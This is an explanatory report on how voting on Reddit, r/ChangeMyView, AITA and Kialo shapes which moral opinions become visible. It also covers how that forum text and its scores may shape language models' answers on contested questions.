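# What language models absorb about contested moral questions from voted forum debates

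## How voted forums work and how their text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it acquires most of its abilities from a very large body of writing called its training corpus. Part of that writing comes from online forums where people argue about right and wrong while readers vote the contributions up or down. The topics range from abortion, eating meat and assisted dying to smaller matters such as whether a guest may leave a wedding early. The votes influence which comments other readers see, and some developers have used them to choose text for training. A model's answers to moral questions may therefore reflect the voting to some degree. It is an open question how strong this effect is, and whether the answers end up closer to the majority view of the forum, the majority view of the public, or something more one-sided than either.

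### Threads, votes and scores

Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators. A user starts a discussion, called a thread, by writing a post. Comments can reply to the post or to other comments, so the thread branches like a tree, as *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Comments that reply directly to the post are called top-level comments.

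Logged-in readers can upvote or downvote any post or comment. Its score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and on Reddit these points make up a user's karma. The score doesn't show how divided readers were, since 20 upvotes and no downvotes give a score of 20, and so do 520 upvotes and 500 downvotes. That difference matters a great deal for a comment on a contested question such as abortion. Reddit discourages downvotes except against spam, off-topic remarks and the like, and the vast majority of votes are upvotes, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Still, voters face no penalty for downvoting, and nothing prevents them from downvoting a view they merely dislike.

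Readers can choose among several sort orders. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) lists them, including "top", which puts the most upvoted items first, and "controversial", which favours items with many votes split about equally. Sorting comments by score favours early comments, because they gather votes before later ones are posted. In October 2009 Reddit introduced another order, "best". The discussion forum Less Wrong then adopted it to help good late comments, as its announcement *New best comment sorting system* explains.

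"Best" ranks a comment by a cautious estimate of the share of readers who would upvote it. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) gives the formula. If n people have voted and a share p of them voted up, the estimate is

(p + z²/2n − z√[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is about 1.645 if the true share is to lie above the estimate with 95% confidence. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote gets 0.68. One with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes gets 0.56, so it ranks lower, although its score is 20 against 9. A comment with a single upvote gets only 0.27, because one vote is thin evidence. For moral argument the formula has a consequence that its inventors probably did not have in mind: a comment that splits its readers 60 to 40 can never rise above 0.60, however many thousands of them vote. Comments that nearly everyone likes will sit above it.

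A comment's visibility also depends on its place in the tree. "Best" ranks a comment only against other replies to the same post or comment, so a good reply to an unpopular comment stays low along with its parent. Reddit hides comments with negative scores, and in 2016 it displayed only the top 200 comments of a thread by default. A program that saved the page as a visitor saw it would have missed the rest.

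### Forums built for moral argument

On the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion with reasons and invites others to argue against it. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta, named after the mathematical symbol for change. Other users also vote on comments, but a comment's score need not reflect whether it changed the poster's view.

On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, users describe a conflict, often with a relative, partner or colleague, and ask whether they acted wrongly. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.8 million weekly visitors in 2026. Commenters give their verdict as one of five codes. The meanings below follow the instructions in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study in which language models judged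 AITA posts.

| Code | Stands for | Who is to blame | Side, when researchers use only two |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The poster | At fault |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party | Not at fault |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both parties | At fault |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Nobody | Not at fault |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | Undecided until the poster says more | Left out |

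Researchers usually group the codes into two sides, as the last column shows. Chen and colleagues do this, as does *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), which also counts the variants for posters who ask about something they haven't done yet. Grouping makes threads easy to compare, but it omits the blame that commenters who write ESH also place on the other party.

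Each post also receives an official verdict. Eighteen hours after the post appears, a bot finds the comment with the highest score and attaches its code to the post as a label, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). The label therefore records one commenter's verdict, which can differ from the majority's. If 55 commenters write YTA and 45 write NTA, but the highest-scoring comment is one of the 45, the label will be NTA. Chen and colleagues instead define the majority by the number of comments on each side. Anyone who trains or tests a model on "the AITA verdict" has to choose between the label and the majority.

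On the debate site Kialo, a debate starts from a thesis. Users attach arguments for and against it, and each argument can attract its own arguments for and against. Readers rate an argument's impact from none to very high. A reader who rejects the thesis can still rate an argument for it highly, a distinction they couldn't express with a single upvote or downvote.

### From the forum to the finished model

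For years developers could download Reddit's posts and comments for free through a public programming interface, and many used them to train language models. Reddit began charging heavy users in 2023. In 2024 it licensed its content to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and later that year to OpenAI (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). By the third quarter of 2026 the site held more than 27 billion posts and comments, and Reddit was preparing to require a login for most reading, partly to prevent unauthorised copying. In September 2026 it announced that it would shut down its RSS feeds, which deliver new posts automatically, on 13 November and end public access to the programming interface in March 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). Developers will probably get more of their new forum text through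 contracts, and outside researchers will find it harder to check what a model was trained on.

After a developer assembles a corpus, pretraining software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. If one commenter wrote that eating meat is wrong and another wrote that it is fine, the model trains on both comments, and no label marks either as correct. The training text includes the votes only if the developer writes the scores into it.

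Few developers publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so, with all the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on text the developer has selected for particular skills, added 100 billion, less than 2% of that amount. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, prepared the models for long documents.

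At this point the model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of an AITA post, it may well write the rest of the post and then some comments. But a base model reflects more than writing found on the web. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and step-by-step reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for the next stage.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation follows. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its common forms, which all start from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one marked. In the older form, developers train a preference model to predict those marks, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the preference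 model rates highly, with a penalty for drifting far from where the assistant started. Direct preference optimisation skips the preference model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3, the developers added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, including solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check.

Preference optimisation also uses a kind of voting, in which people compare an assistant's answers. These people may have nothing in common with forum users, and they judge responses to instructions rather than contributions to a dispute.

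### Contested questions and stances

A moral question is contested when informed people remain divided on it, as they are on abortion, eating meat and assisted dying. Whether one may torture an animal for amusement is not contested, since almost everyone gives the same answer. Many questions fall somewhere in between, and AITA verdicts can be used to measure the division. The consensus level of a thread is the share of commenters who gave the more common of the two folded verdicts. It runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1.0, unanimity. Chen and colleagues use the complement, which they call controversy. If 70 of 100 verdicts fall on one side, the thread has a consensus level of 0.7 and a controversy of 0.3.

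The number describes the thread, so it should be used cautiously as a measure of how contested the question is. Like-minded commenters can reach 0.95 on a matter that divides the country. An AITA thread may split because the poster left out a detail, even though the commenters hold much the same principles. A divided verdict on a family quarrel is therefore only partial evidence about how forums, or models, handle abortion.

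A stance is the position (for, against or neutral) that a text or a model's answer takes on a question. Bhatia and colleagues measure stances only on questions that call for a value judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, and not on factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is. They record the stance towards the topic, so a model that answers "yes, stop it" counts as opposing immigration.

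The researchers collected five answers to each of 550 questions, because a model may answer differently each time. They used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral, then averaged the results by topic to get a distribution over the three stances. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the classification in 92% of cases. The topics, which include immigration, abortion and climate change, are political issues with moral content, whereas the AITA studies measure moral judgments about individual conduct. The two-sided AITA verdict also has no neutral option, which complicates any comparison with those studies.

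### Whose opinions, and what counts as extreme

A model's stances might resemble those of several groups, including the public, a forum's commenters, and its voters. A representative survey can estimate the public majority, which is the most common view among the public. Commenters are a far smaller, self-selected group, and many voters never comment. The forum majority is the most common view among either the commenters or the voters. As the AITA label shows, these two groups can disagree even within a single thread.

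The people who wrote the whole corpus are an even wider group, including journalists, novelists and writers of product manuals. Those who write more also count for more. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* limits this effect by excluding commenters with more than 100 comments, and the remaining 18,111 people still wrote 126,716 verdicts, about seven each. Next-token prediction has no such limit built in, so a prolific commenter contributes to it with every post.

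Commenters also don't judge independently of one another. Chen and colleagues showed 2,159 participants AITA dilemmas, asked for a verdict and a level of confidence, and then asked again. Of those who saw nothing about other people's opinions in between, 5.3% changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 15.9% of those who saw how AITA commenters had split. Seeing the split also made some participants more confident. The participants saw a graphic of percentages, and a live thread with its arguments and jokes may affect people differently, but earlier comments very likely have some effect on later ones.

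Critics who call a model's moral answers "extreme" may mean different things. Some mean that the model takes a position few people hold, for instance that eating meat should carry a prison sentence. Others may mean that its answers are more one-sided than the human opinions they are compared with, which is called narrowing. Suppose that 60% of a forum's commenters favour assisted dying and that a model trained on their comments favours it in 95 of 100 answers. The model has adopted the majority's position, but the minority's has almost vanished from its answers. Still other critics mean the tone, such as insults, contempt and absolute language. A model can narrow while speaking mildly, and a furious comment can defend a view that nearly everyone shares, so a measurement of one of these properties is weak evidence of the others.

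The mix of opinions can change at each step between a forum and a model's answer. Some members of the public join a forum, and some of those write or vote. Their votes, along with any biases behind them, make some comments more prominent and hide others. Developers then choose which threads and comments enter the corpus, sometimes using a vote threshold to exclude text below a minimum score. During pretraining and midtraining, the model learns from the selected text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Some researchers instead train a model directly on the votes or verdicts. Post-training changes the model's probabilities using example answers and preferences from people who may never have visited the forum. Users put questions such as whether assisted dying is wrong to this post-trained model.

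## Which moral views get upvoted

The top comments in a forum debate on whether assisted dying is wrong have passed through several stages of selection, and each stage can make them less representative of what the forum's members think. Researchers have tested a few of these stages in randomised experiments and have studied the others only through correlations. Most of this evidence is about politics or forum comments in general, and little of it is about moral judgments specifically.

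### Who uses Reddit and who writes on it

A quarter of US adults use Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults. Bonnett (2026), in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*, reports that this is one percentage point fewer than a year earlier, but the survey's margin of error is 1.8 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

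Reddit users differ from the public in education, age, gender and politics. In the previous year's survey, reported in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), about 40% of college graduates said they used Reddit, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of people with a high school diploma or less. Adults under 30 used it far more than older adults, men more than women, and Democrats more than Republicans. The polling firm Morning Consult found that 63% of people who visit at least several times a week are men.

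Such differences may matter less than they seem to on a contested moral question. Suppose that 60% of men and 50% of women accept some practice. Then 55% of a public that is half men would accept it, compared with 56.3% of a forum that is 63% male. Age, education and party could widen the gap if they all shifted opinion in the same direction, but a divided public would usually produce a one-sided forum only if people's opinions themselves affected whether they joined. For example, people who already think that eating meat is wrong are much more likely to join r/vegan, whatever their age or education.

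Pew's question also covers everyone who ever uses the site, including people who only read. Those who write do so at very different rates. Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, collected the comments from four political subreddits between July 2016 and December 2019. One was r/The_Donald, a community of Trump supporters that Reddit banned in 2020. It had 545,000 authors, about four times as many as r/Conservative, and 37.7 million comments, about seventeen times as many. The average was 69 comments per author on r/The_Donald, 15 on r/Conservative and 9 on r/SandersForPresident. But within each community, a few heavy users typically write a large part of the text, and many people comment only once or twice.

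People may write differently depending on who else is in the forum. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025), in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, studied how more than a million left-wing and right-wing Reddit users talked about their own side and the other in moral terms. They compared comments in communities of the user's own side, such as r/vegetarian or r/Hunting, with comments in mixed ones such as r/Parenting. According to PsyPost's *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context*, left-leaning users moralised consistently, while right-leaning users' moralising depended more on their audience. The study is observational and measures moral language, so it doesn't show which comments won votes. It suggests that comments in a single community are a poorer guide to the moral views of right-leaning users than to those of left-leaning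 ones.

### What one early vote can do

A high score is hard to interpret because a comment may have earned it on merit or because early votes attracted more votes. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor separated these two effects in an experiment, published in *Science* in 2013 as *Social Influence Bias*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011 on a site similar to Digg and Reddit, whose name the researchers kept secret.

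Right after a user posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The Brazilian outlet Observatório da Imprensa reports 4,049 upvotes and 1,942 downvotes. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, so about 95,000 served as the control group. Because the votes were assigned randomly, the comments in the three groups should have been about equally good, and a systematic difference in their later ratings can be attributed to that one vote.

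The first person to see a comment with an arbitrary upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment. This is a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 first viewers would upvote a control comment, 66 would upvote one with the arbitrary upvote. According to a passage of the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, later readers did not downvote these comments more often to compensate. The advantage therefore grew, and MIT News reports that these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

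Arbitrary downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who apparently wanted to correct an unfair rating. Taylor, one of the three researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

An early upvote might attract different voters, or it might change how the same people vote. The researchers observed the same users repeatedly, so they could examine both possibilities. They found little evidence that the added votes attracted different types of people. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of users, and Taylor concludes that changed opinion explains at least part of the effect.

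The result also varied by subject. Positive herding, the tendency to add upvotes to a comment that already has one, appeared under "politics", "culture and society" and "business". The researchers detected none under "economics", "IT", "fun" or "general news". Arguments about abortion or assisted dying would mostly fall under "politics" or "culture and society", but the experiment did not separate moral disputes from other political and cultural ones. It also does not explain why herding varied by subject. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether it might depend on how subjective or emotional an issue is.

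The 25% figure should not be applied directly to Reddit. In a later experiment that added random votes to Reddit comments, early upvotes brought no gain on average, while early downvotes lowered the final scores. Both experiments support the claim that arbitrary votes can alter later ones, but the results differ on whether undeserved upvotes or undeserved downvotes do the lasting damage. This difference is important for minority views on moral questions, because a good dissenting comment can recover from a hostile first reader if later readers correct unfair downvotes, but probably can't if they add more.

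### Seeing how others judged

Unlike the researchers in those two experiments, Chen and colleagues asked people what they thought about moral questions, using dilemmas from AITA. The wavering described earlier occurred mainly among participants who learned that most commenters disagreed with them. They changed their verdict or lost confidence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for those who learned that they were in the majority.

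After seeing the split, participants became more confident in 25.9% of the judgments that had not started at the highest level of confidence, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Members of the majority gained confidence more often than members of the minority, who were more likely to waver. If the same thing happens in a live thread, later commenters will be more one-sided than if each had judged alone.

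Some participants saw how certain the commenters on each side sounded, instead of how many there were. Participants weakened their view in 18.5% of cases when their own side sounded less certain than the other, and in 5.3% when it sounded at least as certain. This effect is likely to help majorities on AITA as well, because in threads where the minority had less than about 30% of the verdicts, the majority was usually also the more certain side. In evenly split threads, either side could be the more certain one.

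The participants judged privately and cast no votes, so the experiment shows that social information changes moral judgments but not how much it changes scores. Chen and colleagues also left out rare topics and potentially distressing ones, including death, race and sex, which removes much of what people mean by contested moral questions. In the dilemmas they kept, which ranged from etiquette to serious harm, they found no consistent link between severity and the tendency to weaken. This slightly supports extending the result to weightier matters, but people often hold views on abortion as part of a religious or political identity, and a graphic showing what strangers think may change those views far less.

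### Early comments and the top of the page

According to *Meta*, the site in the 2013 experiment did not sort comments by popularity. The herding therefore came from seeing a comment's rating, not from its position on the page. On a site that puts high-scoring comments first, early votes can also attract more votes by moving a comment to where more readers will see it.

To illustrate how much timing and position can affect votes, suppose 1,000 people read a thread, and one in twenty upvotes any given comment they see. A comment that is there from the start and stays at the top gets about 50 upvotes. A second comment, which readers like just as much, arrives after 600 people have left. Only a quarter of the remaining 400 scroll far enough to see it, so it gets about 5.

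The advantage of commenting early doesn't inherently favor any moral view, but it can favor the larger side. Suppose 70% of commenters on an AITA post think the poster did nothing wrong, and that they arrive in random order. The chance that at least two of the first three comments take the majority's side is 78%. If the side that leads at the start goes on to dominate the top of the page, the majority will look larger than it is in most threads, and the minority will dominate in the other 22%. Scores can therefore exaggerate majorities on average and still show the wrong side ahead in a fair number of threads. Real commenters don't arrive in random order. People in one time zone, or people who refresh the page constantly, may get there first every time.

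With this problem in mind, Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes. They note that votes on AITA tend to be heavily skewed towards the majority or the official verdict, which they attribute to "social cascading effects". They add that Reddit supplied only running totals, so anyone who collected the votes later would get different numbers. Counting comments avoids the skew in the votes, though commenters can also read each other's comments and may be influenced by them.

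Attention is also unequal between threads. Of 102,998 AITA posts from 2013 to April 2020, only 9,998 drew at least 50 top-level comments with a usable verdict. Studies of disagreement need many verdicts per post, so they describe only this heavily discussed tenth. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, cite a finding by Gilbert and colleagues that users concentrate on posts that already have high ratings and so overlook others that would have interested them.

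### Votes for one's own side

Reddit users rarely follow the site's voting guidelines, according to Graham and colleagues, cited by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues. Some moderators have hidden the downvote button because users were expressing a preference with it rather than judging whether a comment fitted the subreddit.

Efstratiou brings together several observational studies suggesting that people upvote comments they agree with. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, where people ask for accurate accounts of the past, told interviewers that visitors mostly upvote comments that look attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer upvotes. Users who left the QAnon conspiracy community had begun to receive lower scores on their dissenting comments before they left. The QAnon finding comes closest to a direct test because it concerns dissent within a community, but QAnon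 is not a typical debate forum.

Efstratiou studied whether political communities reward members who also argue with outsiders. He took members of four subreddits who had posted or commented at least once on r/ChangeMyView and paired each with a member of the same subreddit who had not. The paired members were similar in number of comments, share of comments made in the home community, starting date and other measures. The table gives the average scores of both groups' comments.

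| Home subreddit | Political position | Members who used r/ChangeMyView | Similar members who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | Far left | 12.25 | 13.29 |
| r/SandersForPresident | Moderate left | 8.42 | 10.21 |
| r/Conservative | Moderate right | 9.38 | 9.62 |
| r/The_Donald | Far right | 6.54 | 7.54 |

Members who argued with outsiders on r/ChangeMyView received lower comment scores in all four communities, though on r/Conservative the gap was not statistically significant in some tests. Efstratiou describes all the effects as small. Most comments by the two groups scored about the same, and the gap came largely from the highest-scoring comments, which were written by members who stayed away from r/ChangeMyView. Most readers see those comments, so a small average difference could still affect which opinions are visible in a community.

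The study compares kinds of users and doesn't check whether a given comment agreed with the community, so it doesn't establish that voters punished dissent. The r/ChangeMyView users shared news from less one-sided sources, which suggests they held somewhat more moderate views. But they also wrote longer and more difficult comments, sounded less confident and discussed slightly different topics, any of which might have lowered their scores. A cleaner test would show voters the same argument with its conclusion reversed and compare the scores. For example, researchers could write two equally good comments, one for assisted dying and one against, and post each in both communities that lean for it and communities that lean against it.

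Even a mild preference for agreement can distort scores considerably, because a score is upvotes minus downvotes. Suppose 60% of a forum's voters favour assisted dying and 40% oppose it. If everyone upvotes comments on their own side and downvotes the rest, 100 voters give a comment in favour a score of 20 and a comment against a score of −20. The comment in favour stays visible and the one against is hidden, even though 40% of voters agree with it. If only half of the voters vote this way and the others upvote any well-argued comment, a well-argued comment in favour scores 60 and one against scores 40. Reddit is probably much closer to the second case, since the vast majority of its votes are upvotes.

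### Hostile language and the voting buttons

A community might reward hostility separately from agreement. Efstratiou cites an analysis of the subreddit r/The_Donald in which the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than comments with fewer upvotes. This finding concerns votes directly, but it is a correlation within one far-right community. Hostility towards outsiders was also close to the community's own view, so members may have been voting for the opinion, the tone or both. Efstratiou also cites a study of Twitter in which partisan content received more engagement than bipartisan or neutral content. Engagement there is not the same as a score, because Twitter had no public downvote to offset approval.

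The r/ChangeMyView users in Efstratiou's study wrote less hostile comments and received slightly lower scores. He suggests that their moderate language could be one reason. These findings don't support a general rule that Reddit's voters favour anger. Strictly moderated communities such as r/ChangeMyView remove many hostile comments before voters can reward them.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues approached the matter from the side of the buttons. They collected 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018 and asked whether people argue differently when they can vote. Two coders labelled 4,500 comments for thirteen features, such as arguments from facts, unsupported claims, emotional language and "we versus them" rhetoric. The researchers trained a language model on these labels and used it to classify the remaining comments. They then combined the features into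 three styles of discussion:

- Deliberative discussion relies on facts and structured reasons.
- Civic discussion appeals to a shared identity and to specific action.
- Demagogic discussion relies on emotion, unsupported claims and attacks on who people are.

Nine of the subreddits changed their voting buttons during the period. The researchers matched each with a similar subreddit that kept its buttons and compared the changes in the two, a method called difference in differences. Suppose reasoned comments fell from 50% to 48% in a subreddit that removed its downvote button, and from 50% to 45% in the matched subreddit over the same months. The estimated effect of removing the button would be a gain of three percentage points.

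Seven subreddits, including r/politics, r/atheism and r/Conservative, hid the downvote button but kept the upvote button. Deliberative and civic discussion then became more common, and demagogic discussion became less common. On r/politics, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments, and factual or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%, before any adjustment for time or community. When six of the seven later hid the upvote button too, demagogic discussion increased and deliberative and civic discussion declined. On r/Conservative, demagogic arguments rose from 13% to 16%. r/unpopularopinion and r/vegan hid both buttons at once and also became more demagogic and less deliberative.

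This evidence concerns how people write when certain buttons are present, and it doesn't show which comments readers upvoted. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues call their results mainly observational. They controlled for six kinds of community rules, such as bans on hate speech, and argue that moderators changed the buttons for reasons unrelated to the style of discussion. That argument is not entirely convincing, because moderators who hide downvotes to stop their misuse may also be trying to improve the discussion in other ways. The comparison also rests on nine communities, despite the 155 million comments. The result still counts against the simple claim that voting itself makes forums angry, since the subreddits were most demagogic with no voting at all.

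Of the nine subreddits, r/vegan is the most relevant to contested moral questions. Its rules made clear that it represented one group's perspective. Changing the voting buttons there could change how angrily members argued about eating meat but still leave nearly all of them on the same side.

### What downvotes do to dissenters

The most recent evidence points against the idea that downvotes make a forum more uniform by driving dissenters away, at least among people who already comment. Dolan (2026) reports in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* that Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and recorded nearly two million comments in more than 32,000 subreddits.

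The researchers compared users whose karma fell just below a round number with users whose karma stayed at or just above one. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a user whose karma falls from 101 to 99 is more likely to notice than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100, although both lose two points. Which side of the round number a user lands on is close to random, which makes the comparison something like an experiment. Simply comparing downvoted users with others would mislead, because people who post controversial opinions may both attract more downvotes and post more anyway.

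Users who had the more noticeable drop were more likely to post again. They kept posting more until their karma recovered, which suggests that they were trying to repair their reputation. They stayed in the communities where they had lost points and also posted in new ones. In a separate comparison, users whose strongly worded comments fell from a positive to a negative score tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the same subject.

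The study covers Reddit in general, so most of the downvoted comments probably had nothing to do with morality. It also measures how much people post and how intensely they write, but not which positions they take. A user who loses karma for defending the death penalty can regain it by making the same case more politely, saying something the community likes, or posting a joke elsewhere. All three would count as posting more, but only the first keeps the minority view in the discussion.

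Downvotes did not quickly drive people away from r/ChangeMyView either. Efstratiou followed about 77,000 of its users through 2018, examining where they commented next after receiving low scores, and found that they did not leave in the short term. The effect of longer-lasting disapproval was less clear. People who go to a forum to disagree may tolerate more downvotes than most.

Other studies are less favourable to downvotes. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that more downvotes worsened the quality of discussion on several platforms. They also cite Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, who found that after a popular forum removed its downvote button, posts and replies increased, toxicity fell and replies became more diverse. These findings seem to conflict with the milder language that Deolankar, Fong and Sriram observed. The difference may partly arise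 because the latter study compares individual users on a site that still has the button, whereas removing it changes the behaviour of everyone on a forum.

One field experiment suggests how both results could be true. When Matias and colleagues hid downvotes on political subreddits, a larger share of the commenters were people who had not commented there before, according to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues. Active users may therefore write more after a downvote, while the prospect of one keeps some readers from commenting at all. A study that follows only people who already comment would miss those readers. If many of them hold the minority view on a moral question, the forum will look more united than its members are, and counting votes or comments will not reveal their opinions.

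## Whether votes track good arguments

Herding and partisan voting distort scores, but a high score could still be a sign of a good argument. To find out, researchers need a second measure of quality to compare with the score. They have used deltas on r/ChangeMyView, impact ratings on Kialo and the judgments of paid annotators, which measure slightly different things.

### How software finds and ranks arguments

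Argument mining is the automatic identification of arguments in ordinary text. *AMELIA* (2025), which presents a family of language models for argument mining, describes the main tasks as detecting claims and premises and classifying the relations between them. A claim is a statement that someone wants others to accept, and a premise is a reason given for it. Suppose a commenter writes: "Eating meat is wrong. Pigs feel pain, and hardly anyone in a rich country needs bacon. Lions eat meat too, but lions can't choose." The first sentence is the claim, and the second contains two premises that support it. The third raises an objection and then attacks it. A program can identify all of these parts and relations without judging whether the argument is good.

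Judging an argument's quality is a separate task, in which a program may rate one argument, for example as low, medium or high, or choose the better of two. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 46 argumentation tasks and concluded that quality assessment was the hardest skill. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, scored at most 0.48 out of 1 on quality, compared with 0.66 on tasks such as recognising an argument's stance. Increasing model size also improved quality assessment less than most other skills. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty probably lies in the human labels, since people can usually agree on whether a comment opposes the death penalty but agree much less on how well it argues.

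### Three signals from readers

Forums supply judgments of arguments in far greater numbers than paid annotators can.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it records | Main weakness as a measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Any logged-in reader | Upvotes minus downvotes | Mixes quality with agreement, timing and visibility |
| Delta | Usually the poster | A view that changed, at least in part | Rare, and usually one person's reaction |
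| Rated impact | Kialo users | Five levels, from none to very high | Few votes per argument, and raters often disagree |

Deltas have a clear advantage over upvotes on contested moral questions. A reader can upvote an argument against assisted dying because they already opposed it, but a poster who awards a delta is reporting a change of mind. However, *Change My View?* (2026) notes that a delta is an idiosyncratic yes-or-no signal that almost certainly misses smaller shifts in belief. Other readers can also award deltas, which only some studies count.

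### Which replies earn a delta

On r/ChangeMyView, many people reply to the same post to try to change its author's mind, so researchers can compare a reply that succeeded with one that failed. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) did this in *Winning Arguments*, using more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They paired each challenger who earned a delta with the unsuccessful challenger in the same thread whose opening reply was most similar in vocabulary. To measure similarity, they removed common words such as "the", then divided the number of distinct words the two replies shared by the number that appeared in either.

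This matching made the two replies more likely to raise similar points, so the comparison would mostly be about how the challengers expressed them. After leaving out opening replies of fewer than 50 words and threads with fewer than ten challengers, the researchers had 3,456 pairs for training a classifier and 807 for testing it.

Longer replies won more often, and word count alone predicted the winner in about 60% of pairs of opening replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Winning replies also included more links and calmer words. The strongest predictor was a low overlap in content words between the reply and the original post, perhaps because such replies introduced considerations the poster had missed. A classifier using only the word overlap between reply and post chose correctly in 65.1% of the test pairs. Overlap remained about as predictive when the researchers cut the longer reply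 in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so length doesn't explain this result.

In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and early repliers also did better among people new to the subreddit. Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but after five rounds they had virtually no chance. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused posters to change their minds.

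Their classifier is now outdated, but the task is still hard for newer models. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, tested five language models on the 807 test pairs. Accuracy in picking the winner ranged from 54% to 65%, depending on the model and the method. The best result came from OpenAI's o3, which rated each reply on six persuasion strategies, such as justification and attacks on reputation. A small neural network, trained on other pairs from the forum, then used those ratings to choose the winner.

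A later test included GPT-5.5, a considerably stronger model. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, showed eight models one reply at a time and asked whether it would change the poster's view. Half of the replies had earned a delta. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Length and links again predicted deltas. Posters again favoured replies that added new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models did about equally badly on posts making claims of fact, value and policy.

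These failures don't show that the models misjudge quality, because a poster may find a mediocre argument convincing if it addresses the one point they were unsure about. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to detect which of 19 basic values each person expressed in exchanges on social, moral and political topics. Commenters were more likely to earn a delta from posters whose values already resembled their own, and the two people's expressed values also moved closer together during successful conversations. An argument against eating meat that appeals to tradition may therefore persuade one poster and not another.

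### Using the score instead

Wei, Liu and Li (2016) measured persuasiveness by comment score in *Is This Post Persuasive?*. They considered deltas too scarce, since only 0.5% of the comments in their 1,785 r/ChangeMyView threads had one, and they argued that a comment can be persuasive without changing anyone's mind. But scores were weak evidence too, because about 42% of comments had a score of one, which on Reddit means no votes beyond the author's own, and comments after the first thirty averaged less than one.

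The researchers trained software to rank the first ten comments of each thread by their eventual score. The table shows how well several methods chose the top comment, on a scale where 1 is a perfect choice.

| Information used | Result |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.26 |
| Surface features of the text, such as length | 0.37 |
| Author's earlier deltas | 0.38 |
| Order of arrival | 0.46 |
| Features of the argument, such as relevance and originality | 0.48 |
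| All of these, plus the replies each comment drew | 0.52 |

The argument features helped predict the score, but software that used only the order of arrival did almost as well, even though all ten comments had come early. Current models would extract more from the text than the word counts and similarity measures of 2016, so the table probably understates the role of argument. It doesn't similarly overstate the role of timing, because the order of arrival is easy to measure exactly.

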